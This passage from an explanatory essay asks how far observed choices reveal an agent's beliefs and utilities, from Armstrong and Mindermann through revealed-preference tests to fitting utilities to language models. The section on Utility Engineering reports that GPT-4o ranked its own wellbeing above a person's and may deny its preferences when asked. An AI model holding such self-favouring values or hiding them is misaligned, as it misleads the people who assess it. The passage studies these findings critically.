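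Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied this problem because some AI systems are designed to learn what people want by watching them. They suppose the observer knows a person's policy, meaning what she would do in every situation, and wants to split it into a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all her reasoning, including biases and mistakes. A planner and reward function fit if the planner, applied to that reward function, yields her policy.

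Any reward function is compatible with an agent's policy, because some planner, or decision rule, returns that policy whatever the reward. Watching the agent for longer won't show which reward function is hers, since the observer already knows everything she would do.

Scientists usually deal with such freedom by preferring simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. These three pairs all fit her policy:

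- a planner that ignores rewards and outputs her policy, with a reward of 0 for everything
- a planner that takes the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else

We can't learn anything about what she wants from any of these three pairs, but all are nearly as simple as a fitting pair can be. A program for any fitting pair can produce her policy with a little extra code that applies the planner to the reward, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. A program for the policy, in turn, needs only a few more lines to produce any of the three pairs.

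Every pair of planner and reward function also has a reversed version, which multiplies all the rewards by −1 and replaces the planner with one that treats each reward as its negative. The two changes cancel, so reversing the pair that truly describes her leaves the predicted choices the same. For an expected utility maximiser, this means keeping her credences, reversing her utilities and supposing that she picks the option with the lowest expected utility. The walker with the umbrella may want to stay dry and choose what she expects to be best, or she may want to get wet and always choose what she expects to be worst. The reversed pair takes only two more minus signs to write down, so the observer has almost no reason to reject it on grounds of simplicity.

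These results depend on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that any reasonable language can briefly express operations like reversing a sign. They also conjecture that the true pair is more complex than the three above, because it has to specify exactly how large each bias is. In one experiment, an irrelevant number affected what people would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine. Their main point needs only the reversed pair, which is about as simple as the true one, however complex the true one is.

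### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. The observer can't infer these from the policy. People must share some of them, since they often agree about what somebody else wants.

The observer could assume that the walker prefers more money to less, other things being equal. If she takes $10 over $5, he can then reject the reversed pair, which implies that she wanted the smaller sum. He can reject the planner that ignores rewards by assuming that she would have acted differently if she had wanted something else. He can exclude a reward for whatever she happens to do by requiring that rewards depend only on outcomes and stay the same across situations, much as Savage attached utilities to consequences.

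The observer still has to limit the planners that remain. Many methods assume that people usually choose the better option but make random errors. Armstrong and Mindermann object that human errors are often systematic, so an observer who assumes they are random will mistake a repeated error for a desire. Other researchers allow for particular biases, such as short-sightedness, and estimate them together with preferences, but this works only if they have included the biases people really have.

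Even assuming that someone is perfectly rational may not be enough to identify their beliefs and desires. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want his money and infer from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and infer from his confidence that he will probably win. Alice is rational under both explanations, but they give her opposite desires and opposite beliefs.

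If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read her code to see whether she estimates her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she calls when her chances are good or when they are bad. But he would have to know that the variable labelled as her chance of winning represents that chance.

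## How much can finitely many choices determine?

The theorems so far assume that an observer knows infinitely many of an agent's preferences. In practice, he has only a finite list of her choices. If she maximises expected utility, the option she chooses has at least as much expected utility as the one she rejects, so each choice implies an inequality involving her credences and utilities. The credence–utility pairs that satisfy all the inequalities form a region. If the choices rule out some pairs but leave more than one in this region, her credences and utilities are partially identified.

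### Four choices

Suppose that, for the agent, a holiday has utility 1, getting nothing has utility 0, and a camera has some utility *v* in between. Let *p* be her credence that it will rain tomorrow, and assume that the weather doesn't change what the prizes are worth to her. Each possible pair (*p*, *v*) is then a point in the unit square, with *p* on the horizontal axis and *v* on the vertical axis.

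She makes the four choices below. A prize that depends on the weather comes with nothing if the weather is wrong.

| She chooses | Instead of | So | Share of the square left |
|---|---|---|---|
| the camera | the holiday if it rains | *v* > *p* | 50% |
| the holiday if it rains | the camera if it stays dry | *v* < *p*/(1 − *p*) | 19% |
| the holiday if it stays dry | the holiday if it rains | *p* < 1/2 | 7% |
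| the camera | a 50% chance of the holiday | *v* > 1/2 | 4% |

After she chooses the camera over the holiday if it rains, the region is the triangle above the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. If she also prefers the holiday if it rains to the camera if it stays dry, *p* must be greater than (1 − *p*)*v*, which removes everything above a curve that starts at the bottom left corner and reaches the top of the square at *p* = 1/2. About a fifth of the square is left, but the observer still can't rule out any value of *p* or *v* taken alone. For example, *p* = 0.05 with *v* = 0.051 fits both choices, and so does *p* = 0.9 with *v* = 0.95.

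Her preference for betting on dry weather removes the right half of the square. The remaining region widens from a point at the bottom left corner to the line *p* = 1/2, where *v* can be anything from 1/2 to 1. Her choice of the camera over an even chance of the holiday then removes the part below *v* = 1/2. This leaves a region with three corners, at (*p*, *v*) = (1/3, 1/2), (1/2, 1/2) and (1/2, 1).

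The last choice has nothing to do with rain, but it raises the lower bound on the agent's credence in rain from 0 to 1/3. Since *v* must be less than *p*/(1 − *p*), *v* can be greater than 1/2 only if *p* is greater than 1/3.

The observer now knows that *p* is between 1/3 and 1/2 and that *v* is between 1/2 and 1, but these ranges are not independent. A credence of 0.35 and a utility of 0.9 are each possible, but not together, because she would then have preferred a bet that wins her the camera in dry weather to one that wins her the holiday in rain.

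He can already predict some of her other choices. Every pair in the region implies that she would rather have the holiday if it rains than a 30% chance of the holiday, but different pairs imply different choices when the chance is 40%. If she took the 30% chance, no pair would fit all her choices. That could be because she made a mistake, because the prizes are worth more to her in some weather, or because she does not maximise expected utility.

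### Running out of questions

With two kinds of weather, three prizes and no lotteries, there are only nine options to compare, because there are only nine ways to assign one prize to rain and one to dry weather. Suppose the agent also prefers getting the camera for certain to getting the holiday only if it stays dry, so *v* is greater than 1 − *p*. This settles her ranking of all nine options, but *p* could still be anything from about 0.38 to 0.5, and *v* anything from 0.5 to 1.

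Savage avoided this by requiring infinitely many states. Anscombe and Aumann avoided it by adding a roulette wheel, which gives the observer as many further comparisons as needed.

A stronger assumption can replace some of the questions. *A Finitistic Axiomatization of Subjective Probability and Utility* follows Ramsey's strategy with a finite set of outcomes equally spaced in utility. The camera would then have a utility of exactly 1/2. Equal spacing makes measurement much easier, but it is a substantial claim about what the agent wants, and few sets of real prizes would satisfy it.

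### Does any probability fit?

An observer with four choices can draw the region and see whether it is empty, but with hundreds he needs a test. Linear inequalities have no solution exactly when some combination of them gives a contradiction, such as 0 > 0. Each of the tests below checks for such a combination.

An agent's ranking of events by likelihood can obey de Finetti's laws and still fit no probability function. Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg proved this in 1959 with an example that uses five states. Suppose Damson and Elm join Ash, Birch and Cedar in the horse race, and the agent makes these judgements about which horse will win:

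| Less likely | More likely |
|---|---|
| Cedar | Ash or Birch |
| Birch or Damson | Ash or Cedar |
| Ash or Elm | Birch or Cedar |
| Ash, Birch or Cedar | Damson or Elm |

As van Eijck and Renne (2014) explain in *Belief as Willingness to Bet*, these four judgements can be part of a ranking that obeys all of de Finetti's laws. But no probabilities fit them. Ash, Birch and Cedar each appear twice in each column, and Damson and Elm each appear once in each, so the probabilities in the two columns must have the same total. Yet the right column's total would have to be larger, because every event on the right is supposed to be more likely than the one on its left.

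We can also think of the events as betting tickets. The agent prefers each ticket on the right to the one on its left, but whichever horse wins, the four tickets on the right win the same number of prizes as the four on the left.

Dana Scott showed in 1964 that ruling out such cases is enough. His condition concerns two lists of events of the same length, in which each event on the first list is at most as likely as its counterpart on the second. If every state belongs to as many events on the first list as on the second, each event must be exactly as likely as its counterpart. A complete ranking of the events fits some probability function exactly when it meets this condition for lists of every length, ranks no event below the impossible event, and ranks the certain event above the impossible event. *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) explains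 that the proof uses linear algebra or linear programming.

A ranking that passes this test can still fit a range of probability assignments. In the original race between three horses, suppose the agent thinks Ash is likelier to win than Birch, and Birch likelier than Cedar, but that Ash will more likely lose than win. Credences of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 in the three horses fit her ranking of every event, and so do 0.48, 0.27 and 0.25.

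### Does any utility fit?

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat found a similar test for utility that uses purchases at known prices. Suppose a shopper spends $10 in each of two weeks. In the first week apples cost $1 and loaves $2, and she buys two apples and four loaves. In the second week the prices are reversed, and she buys four apples and two loaves. In each week she could have bought the other week's basket for $8 and had $2 left. If she always prefers having more, her first purchase shows that she prefers the basket with more bread, and her second shows that she prefers the basket with more apples.

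The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) forbids conflicts like this, including longer ones that pass through several baskets. Afriat's theorem states that a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function explains it. An observer can check this by looking for a utility *uₜ* for the basket bought in each week *t*, and a positive value λ*ₜ* for an extra dollar that week, such that for any two weeks *s* and *t*

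*uₛ* ≤ *uₜ* + λ*ₜ* × (cost of basket *s* at week *t*'s prices − cost of basket *t*)

For the shopper, the bracket is −2 in both directions, so each basket would need a lower utility than the other.

Afriat also proved that if some utility function for an agent who wants more explains her purchases, a continuous and concave one does too. With a concave function, each extra unit of a good adds no more utility than the last. So a finite list of purchases can't show that her utility function isn't continuous and concave. If the purchases satisfy GARP, she could be maximising a utility function, but many different ones will usually fit.

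### Does any pair fit?

GARP does not involve beliefs. Echenique and Saito (2015), in *Savage in the Market*, found a test for subjective expected utility. Their agent spends a budget on claims that each pay $1 in a particular state. They assume that each extra dollar is worth no more to her than the last, and that a sum of money has the same utility in every state.

Suppose one claim pays if it rains and another if it stays dry. If the agent buys more rain claims than dry claims, her odds for rain, *p*/(1 − *p*), must be at least the price of a rain claim divided by the price of a dry claim. Otherwise she would do better to move some of her spending to dry claims, because they would have a higher expected payout per dollar and would pay when she had less money. If she buys more dry claims, her odds for rain are at most the price ratio.

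For example, if rain claims cost 40 cents and dry claims 80 cents, and she buys more rain claims, her odds for rain are at least 1/2, so *p* is at least 1/3. If both cost 60 cents and she buys more dry claims, *p* is at most 1/2. These two purchases give the same range for her credence as the four choices above.

Now suppose her purchases are different:

| Price of a rain claim | Price of a dry claim | Her payout if it rains | Her payout if it stays dry |
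|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cents | 40 cents | $10 | $8 |
| 60 cents | 60 cents | $6 | $7 |

By the same reasoning, the first row implies that *p* is at least 2/3, and the second implies that it is at most 1/2. So no credence fits both rows, whatever concave utility function she has.

With more states and purchases, an observer needs a general rule. If the agent's utility is smooth, then for each state in which she buys claims

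credence in the state × utility of one more dollar there = λ × price of the claim

where λ is the utility of an extra dollar to spend in that purchase. The observer can see only the prices and payouts. But he can divide these equations by one another so that the credences and the λs cancel, leaving the utilities of extra dollars on one side and prices on the other. He doesn't know these utilities, but he knows that an extra dollar is worth no more where the payout is larger.

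This leads to Echenique and Saito's axiom, which applies to any list of pairs of payouts with the larger payout first in each pair. If each state and each purchase appears as often among the larger payouts as among the smaller ones, then the product of the prices of the larger payouts, divided by the product of the prices of the smaller ones, must not exceed 1. In the table, the pairs ($10, $8) and ($7, $6) give a ratio of (80 × 60)/(40 × 60) = 2, which violates the axiom.

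Echenique and Saito proved that a finite list of purchases satisfies the axiom exactly when some credences and some concave utility function explain it. A computer can check this efficiently with linear programming. The test covers only money, not several kinds of goods in each state, and it assumes that utility is concave.

They also give a weaker axiom for agents whose utility depends on the state. It compares payouts only within the same state. The purchases in the table satisfy it, so the agent may just need money more when it rains. The limits on her credence came from comparing payouts in rain with payouts in dry weather, and the observer can't make those comparisons without assuming that money is worth the same to her in both.

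Echenique, Imai and Saito (2019), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, tested students in a laboratory and a general sample of Americans. Most people's choices were consistent with maximising some utility function, but not with subjective expected utility. They responded to price changes in the right direction, but not by enough. For these people, the region of credence-utility pairs that fit their choices is empty, so even a best-fitting pair would describe beliefs and desires that don't explain what they chose.

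### Scoring language models

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using these theorems to score language models. A researcher would generate many artificial choice problems, collect the model's answers, and calculate how far the answers are from fitting some probability function, utility function, or pair of the two. This requires no list of correct answers. Researchers could also use the score as a penalty during training.

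Andrews suggests a separate score for each kind of answer:

- For stated probabilities, the score is the profit that a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. If a model gives rain and no rain a probability of 0.6 each, he can sell it a ticket for each event that pays 50 cents, charging 30 cents per ticket. He collects 60 cents, pays out 50 and keeps 10 cents whatever the weather.
- For purchases of goods, an index measures how much the observer has to shrink the budgets to remove every conflict. The shopper with the apples and bread scores 0.8, because each basket she rejected would have cost 80% of what she spent. A perfect score is 1.
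- For claims on states, the observer asks how much he has to reduce the larger payout in each pair before the data pass. The purchases in the table above pass if he counts a payout as larger only when it would still be larger after losing a seventh of its value. They score 6/7, or about 0.86.

Andrews cites tests in which Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets to spend, and its average score on the index for purchases was above 0.997. But these tests used only two goods and fairly few budgets, which made them easier to pass. Any finite test has the same problem, since an agent who makes only one choice can hardly fail.

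Andrews writes that applications to language models of joint tests of beliefs and utilities, such as Echenique and Saito's, "appear not to exist". None seems to have appeared since his August 2026 version. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) comes close, because it asks models to choose between portfolios and tests whether a single utility function fits their choices. But the prompt states each portfolio's expected return and risk, so the test doesn't reveal what the models themselves consider likely.

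A model that passed a joint test would act as if it had some credences and utilities, but the result would not show which ones. Andrews stresses that both could be terrible. He suggests that researchers could then study the whole set of credences and utilities that fit the model's choices. This seems better than reporting one fitted pair, because the size of the set would show how much the choices determine.

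A model may also answer the same problem differently when the wording changes. Andrews would count such differences as violations, but would give the model a fixed role within each batch of questions, since its answers as a weather forecaster need not agree with its answers in another role. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that the results of existing tests vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. It treats these results as diagnostics of a trained system, not as evidence of a stable utility function.

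### Allowing for errors

Exact tests treat every choice as deliberate, so a single slip can rule out the agent's true credences and utilities. Many researchers instead assume that she usually, but not always, chooses the better option. A common model of this kind is softmax:

probability of choosing option *r* = exp(α*V*(*r*)) / Σ exp(α*V*(*j*))

Here *V*(*r*) is the expected utility of *r*, and the sum covers all the options on offer. The number α determines how closely the agent's choices follow expected utility. At α = 0 she chooses at random, and as α grows she becomes almost certain to choose the best option. Thurstone's model, which the next section describes, uses a different kind of noise.

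Errors make each answer less reliable, but they let the observer learn how much better the camera is than the holiday if it rains, rather than only that it is better. He can repeat the question to estimate the odds that she takes the camera, and the logarithm of those odds is α(*v* − *p*).

Suppose *p* = 0.4, *v* = 0.6 and α = 10. Offered the camera or a bet that wins the holiday if it rains, the agent will take the camera 88% of the time. Offered that same bet or one that wins the camera if it stays dry, she will take the bet on rain 60% of the time. Offered the holiday if it rains or the holiday if it stays dry, she will bet on dry weather 88% of the time. If the observer knew these three frequencies exactly, he could solve for *p*, *v* and α. Without errors, the same three questions left a region of possible pairs (*p*, *v*).

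But he has to estimate the frequencies from a limited number of answers. If he asks each question 25 times, the expected counts are 22, 15 and 22. By chance he might see 20, 15 and 24, and conclude that *p* is 0.35 and *v* is 0.48. So a quantity can be identifiable in principle, meaning that unlimited data would determine it, while the available data give only a rough estimate.

### Helzner's simulations

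Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, studied this difference in detail using the softmax model. Each option has a list of numerical features, and a table of weights turns them into the agent's credences about the option's consequences. The worst consequence has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. The simulations use three consequences, so only the middle one's utility is unknown, like *v* above.

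Helzner first asks what unlimited data would reveal:

- α is identifiable if we know the expected utilities and some menu has options that differ in expected utility. If we don't know them, the choices reveal only α multiplied by the differences between them. Halving these differences and doubling α would leave every choice probability the same.
- Utilities are identifiable from choices among lotteries with known probabilities, provided the lotteries are varied enough and the menus connect them. These choices don't depend on the belief weights at all.
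- Belief weights affect choices only through expected utilities, so the observer needs at least as many independent differences in expected utility as there are free weights. The simulations had 10 free weights and up to 14 such differences. Helzner checked numerically that this was enough to determine the weights locally, meaning that no small change in them would go unnoticed.

Helzner then simulated agents with known parameters and tried to recover those parameters from the agents' choices. The Bayesian method he used starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible parameters, and updates it on the choices to give a range for each parameter. It recovered α quite well, and the 90% range for α contained the true value in 45 of 50 simulations. But the ranges for beliefs and utilities stayed wide, because a change in one could almost offset a change in the other.

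Helzner tested whether known probabilities would help by comparing two sets of 50 choices by the same simulated agents. One set contained only choices whose probabilities depended on the agent's beliefs. The other replaced 25 of these with choices among lotteries with known probabilities. Over 100 simulations, the known probabilities narrowed the range for utility by only about 0.8%, and the average error hardly changed.

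The known probabilities did not make the estimate of α detectably more accurate either. Its error was 8% larger with them, with an uncertainty range from 22% larger to 7% smaller. Doubling the number of ordinary choices from 25 to 50 reduced the error by 27%.

Anscombe and Aumann's theorem, which uses known probabilities to separate beliefs from utilities, assumes choices without errors, and the simulated agents made many errors. The typical value of α was about 1. An agent with α = 1 choosing between the camera and an even chance of the holiday will take the camera 52.5% of the time if the camera's utility is 0.6, and 47.5% if it is 0.4. An observer would need about 400 answers for this gap to be twice the standard error of the measured frequency.

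The gain of less than 1% therefore depends on the design. Helzner did not choose the lotteries to be as informative as possible, and suggests that a later study could compare the middle consequence with an even chance of the best and worst. In the worked example, this comparison showed that *v* was above 1/2. Known probabilities could be much more useful with more consistent agents and better questions, but the simulations show that including them does not guarantee a good estimate.

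The simulations also passed a standard check of whether the calculated ranges contain the true values as often as they should. Ranges can pass this check and still be too wide to be useful, just as a weather forecaster who always gives the average chance of rain may be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing wet days from dry ones.

### Trials on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Helzner also applied the method to two older language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one task, the model chose which insurance claim to send for investigation. The three possible consequences were that neither, one or both of two investigators would agree that the claim deserved investigation. In the other task, the model chose among gambles on urns like Ellsberg's, with prizes from $0 to $3. Each task had 30 items, and each menu offered two, three or four of them.

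The model first wrote an assessment of each item. Another program converted the assessments into lists of 32 numbers, which served as the features. The model then chose among the items based on its assessments. Helzner repeated this at five settings of the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and collected 300 choices at each.

The table shows how α changed for each unit of temperature, with 90% ranges in brackets:

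| | Insurance claims | Urn gambles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −24.6 (−52.4 to −6.7) | −38.4 (−72.1 to −10.0) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −2.9 (−42.9 to 30.8) | −15.0 (−52.2 to 19.6) |

GPT-4o followed expected utility less closely at higher temperatures in both tasks. On the urn gambles, the estimate of α fell from about 110 at temperature 0 to 52 at temperature 1.5. Helzner found no clear trend for Claude, but in the insurance task the study could reliably detect only a change of about 36 or more per unit of temperature, so it would have missed a change as large as GPT-4o's.

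These figures are for the same model at different temperatures, and Helzner warns against using them to rank the two models by rationality. Temperature affected the written assessments as well as the final choices, so the figures reflect the whole procedure.

The trials reveal much less about what the models believed or wanted. There were 64 free belief weights in the insurance task and 96 in the urn task, but only 29 independent differences in expected utility, so no number of further choices among the same items could determine the weights. Helzner also notes that with 32 features for 30 items, the weights can give every item its own credences, unrelated to the others. So whatever utility we assign to the middle consequence in the insurance task, some set of beliefs about the 30 claims will produce exactly the same choice probabilities. The neighbour had this problem with the umbrella,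 and 300 choices at each temperature don't solve it here.

The same freedom affects α. Because each item can have its own credences, the choices don't rule out doubling α and halving all the differences in expected utility. The estimates of α therefore depend partly on Helzner's prior for the belief weights. The comparison between temperatures is more reliable, because the prior was the same at every temperature and the pattern in the table held when Helzner tried three other priors for α.

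The urn trials also can't show whether either model's choices reflect an aversion to unknown chances, as many people's do in Ellsberg's experiment. A model that avoided urns with unknown contents could look like an expected utility maximiser that has pessimistic beliefs about those urns or makes more random errors.

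## What does a utility fitted to a language model's forced choices measure?

Helzner tried to jointly estimate the beliefs and utilities of two language models. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied many more models but estimated only their utilities. They concluded that large models have coherent value systems, some of them disturbing. GPT-4o, for instance, seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. But the fitted utilities mix what a model wants with what it believes, so a finding like this could reflect either.

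### Choosing between two descriptions

The researchers used 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". One described an asteroid devastating the Earth. They tested 23 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Newer models have since superseded all of these.

Each question presented two of the descriptions as options A and B. The prompt stated that they "describe observations about the state of the world", asked which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". The choice was forced because the model couldn't answer that it liked both equally or had no preference.

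Some models favour one answer letter, so Mazeika and colleagues asked each question ten times with the options in each order and averaged the results. The 500 descriptions form 124,750 pairs, but according to the later NeurIPS version of the paper, they used only 8,965 of them to fit the utilities. An algorithm picked pairs that seemed close in value and descriptions it had compared least often.

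### From frequencies to numbers

To turn these frequencies into utilities, the researchers used a random utility model that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927. It assumes that a description's utility varies from one answer to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The language model picks *x* over *y* whenever *x* happens to have the higher utility, so

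P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ(*x*)² + σ(*y*)²) )

Here Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. If a bicycle's mean utility is 1 higher than a book's and both have σ = 1, the model picks the bicycle with probability Φ(1/√2), or 76%. The researchers searched for the values of μ and σ whose predicted probabilities best matched the observed frequencies. Each description's μ is its fitted utility.

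If a language model always gave the same answer to the same question, its choices would reveal only how it ranks the options. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that any utilities that preserve this ranking represent the preferences equally well. The distances between the fitted utilities come from how often the model chooses one option over another, together with an assumption about how that frequency depends on utility.

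Suppose a model picks the bicycle over the book 75% of the time, the book over a pen 75% of the time, and the bicycle over the pen 90% of the time. Two different rules fit these frequencies exactly:

| Rule | Pen | Book | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, with α = 1 | 0 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Chance of choosing each option is proportional to its utility | 1 | 3 | 9 |

On the first scale, the book is halfway between the pen and the bicycle. On the second, the step from the book to the bicycle is three times as large as the step from the pen to the book. More data of the same kind would not help us choose between the scales, because each number on the second is the exponential of the number on the first, so the two rules always predict the same frequencies. Thurstone's rule, with the same σ for all three prizes, also puts the book halfway. It predicts that the model will pick the bicycle over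 the pen 91% of the time instead of 90%, a difference too small to detect with 20 answers.

### How well the numbers fit

The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to GPT-4o's choices correctly predicted 92.0% of its preferences in pairs left out of the fitting. When they fitted utilities to random answers, the figure was 50.3%. The fit was generally better for models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

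The researchers also looked for preference cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples. In the largest models, the probability of a cycle was below 1%. The conference version gives the logarithm of GPT-4o's probability as −1.61, which corresponds to about 2.5% if the base is 10 and more if the logarithm is natural, so GPT-4o doesn't seem to be one of the models below 1%.

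Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini barely changed when the questions were translated into six other languages, given typing errors, relabelled with different option names or placed after a long programming task. They compared the versions by correlating their utilities. Because the descriptions range from minor gifts to global disasters, the correlation could be high even if a model often reversed its ranking of descriptions that are close in value.

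The utilities also partly predicted answers outside the forced-choice format. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

### Exchange rates between lives

To compare how much a model values different people's lives, the researchers varied the number of lives in a description. For each group *X*, they fitted a curve to the utilities of different numbers *N*:

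*U*(*N* lives in group *X*) = *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*

They then found the numbers at which two groups' curves give the same utility. Suppose *a* is 2 for both groups, while *b* is 4.6 for the first group and 0 for the second. One life in the first group then has utility 4.6. The second group's curve reaches 4.6 when 2 × ln(*N*) = 4.6, at about ten lives.

GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It also ranked American lives below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani lives. In a similar test with years of healthy life, it ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such preferences when someone asks about them directly.

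Exchange rates depend less on Thurstone's assumption than the distances between utilities do. Two options have equal utility when the model picks each half the time, and they stay equal on any scale that keeps the order. But a model could be indifferent between ten lives in one group and one in another without valuing the lives differently.

### Beliefs inside the fitted utilities

Unlike a consequence in Savage's theory, "You receive a kayak" leaves out most of what an agent might care about, including whether you live near water. To rank this description, a model has to rely on its beliefs about the rest of the situation. The fitted utility is therefore closer to Jeffrey's desirability, which depends on credences as well as values. The prompt's wording encourages this reading, since the options are called "observations" and the question is about the states they imply.

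One experiment in *Utility Engineering* shows how much beliefs matter. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting points and two possible endings. In one, Bob either works hard for a promotion or doesn't, and then either gets the promotion or burns out and leaves the company. The researchers set the chance of promotion at 70% if he works hard and 20% if he doesn't. If promotion is worth 1 and burning out is worth 0, working hard should be worth 0.7 and not working hard 0.2.

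The utilities of more capable models fitted this pattern better. The fit was much worse when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely. They concluded that models value some things as means to an end. This also means that the utility of "Bob works hard" partly reflects the model's belief about what hard work leads to.

The researchers also trained simple linear models to predict the fitted utilities from a language model's internal activity. For larger language models, these predicted utilities matched the model's choices nearly as accurately as the fitted ones did. This is evidence that something inside the language model tracks the fitted utilities. But the linear models learned from utilities fitted to the same choices, so the result can't show whether what they detect is a value or a mixture of values and beliefs.

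Mazeika and colleagues mention a related problem among their limitations. A model that believes cancer has already been cured may assign low utility to observing that it has been cured. Jeffrey's theory predicts this, because something the agent already believes is hardly news, so its desirability is close to 0. They report little distortion from this in practice, but recommend giving all models the same background assumptions in future. This would especially help to explain their finding that more capable models have more similar utilities, which may be because these models want more similar things or just because they have more similar beliefs.

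Now suppose a model values lives in two countries equally. Saving 100 people in either country is worth 100 to it, and saving nobody is worth 0. It has to compare two descriptions, each of which reports that rescuers saved 100 people from a flood. Its credence that the rescue happened as described is 0.9 for the first country but only 0.45 for the second, perhaps because it considers reports from the second less reliable. If a report is false, nobody was saved. The desirabilities are then

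- rescue in the first country: 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90
- rescue in the second country: 0.45 × 100 + 0.55 × 0 = 45

A researcher who treats the descriptions as outcomes will conclude that the model values lives in the first country twice as much.

With a logarithmic curve, the exchange rate can be much more than two. Suppose that saving *N* people is worth 1 + ln(*N*), and saving nobody is still worth 0. A report of ten people saved in the first country is worth 0.9 × (1 + ln 10), or 2.97. A report from the second country must describe about 272 people to be worth as much, because 0.45 × (1 + ln 272) is also 2.97. Credences of 0.9 and 0.53 would be enough to make ten people in the first country match a hundred in the second, the same ratio as between Japanese and American lives.

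Taking each description as true would remove a model's doubts about whether the rescue happened, but not its beliefs about who was rescued. A defender could argue that the model should take the descriptions as true because the prompt asks about the implied state of the world. Even then, if the model values each year of life equally, and expects the people in the first country to live for another 60 years and those in the second for another 30, it will again value the first rescue twice as much.

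These numbers are invented, and GPT-4o may really have valued some lives more than others. Researchers could test this by adding details to the descriptions, such as the ages of the people saved and independent confirmation of the rescue. If the exchange rate stayed near ten, unequal values would be a more plausible explanation.

### Lotteries with stated and unstated probabilities

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models follow expected utility. Some options were explicit lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They fitted a utility to each lottery from the model's choices and compared it with the average utility of the prizes, weighted by the stated probabilities. The gap between the two was smaller in more capable models, and the correlation between the average gap and the MMLU score was −0.87.

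This test checks the distances between utilities as well as their order. In the example with the pen, the book and the bicycle, a lottery with an even chance of the bicycle or the pen should be as good as the book on the first scale. On the second scale, the lottery is worth (9 + 1)/2 = 5 and the book only 3, so the model should prefer the lottery. A low error therefore supports the distances that come from Thurstone's assumption, provided the model adopts the probabilities in the prompt.

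Other options were implicit lotteries, which describe an uncertain event without giving probabilities. One was "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028". Its utility should be the average of the utilities of particular Democrats winning. The error was again smaller in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.68.

Calculating this average requires a probability for each candidate. The February 2025 version of the paper does not state which probabilities the researchers used, and the meaning of the result depends on where they came from. If they were the researchers' own estimates, a model could average perfectly and still fail because it expected a different candidate to win. More capable models might then have had smaller errors only because their forecasts were closer to the researchers'. If the researchers instead chose the probabilities that best fitted the utilities, the test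 would be very easy to pass. With two candidates, a model would fail only if it ranked a Democratic win above both of them or below both.

The averaging in this test is Jeffrey's formula, so Bolker's transformation applies to it. Suppose Adams and Brown are the only Democrats who could win. The new pair below comes from the original by the same transformation as in the job example, with *c* = 0.5:

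| | Original credence | Original desirability | New credence | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams wins | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Brown wins | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| A Democrat wins | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| A Republican wins | 0.5 | −1.4 | 0.15 | −4.67 |

Both pairs rank the four results in the same order, and both pass the averaging test. In the original pair, (0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.5) / 0.5 is 1.4, and in the new pair, (0.6 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.4) / 0.85 is about 0.82. The same holds for every pair that Bolker's transformation allows. So if a model's choices pass this test, we still don't know whether its credence in a Democratic win is 50% or 85%.

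A separate measurement of the model's beliefs would narrow down the possible pairs of probabilities and desirabilities. If a Democrat wins, the probability that the winner is Adams is 60% in the original pair and about 71% in the new one. If the model's own probability is 60%, the new desirabilities fail the test, because 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.4 is 0.76 instead of 0.82. Thurstone's assumption also favours one pair over the other, since the distances between their desirabilities differ. But using it would make the credences attributed to the model depend on an assumption about the noise in its answers.

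### Slightly better and slightly worse

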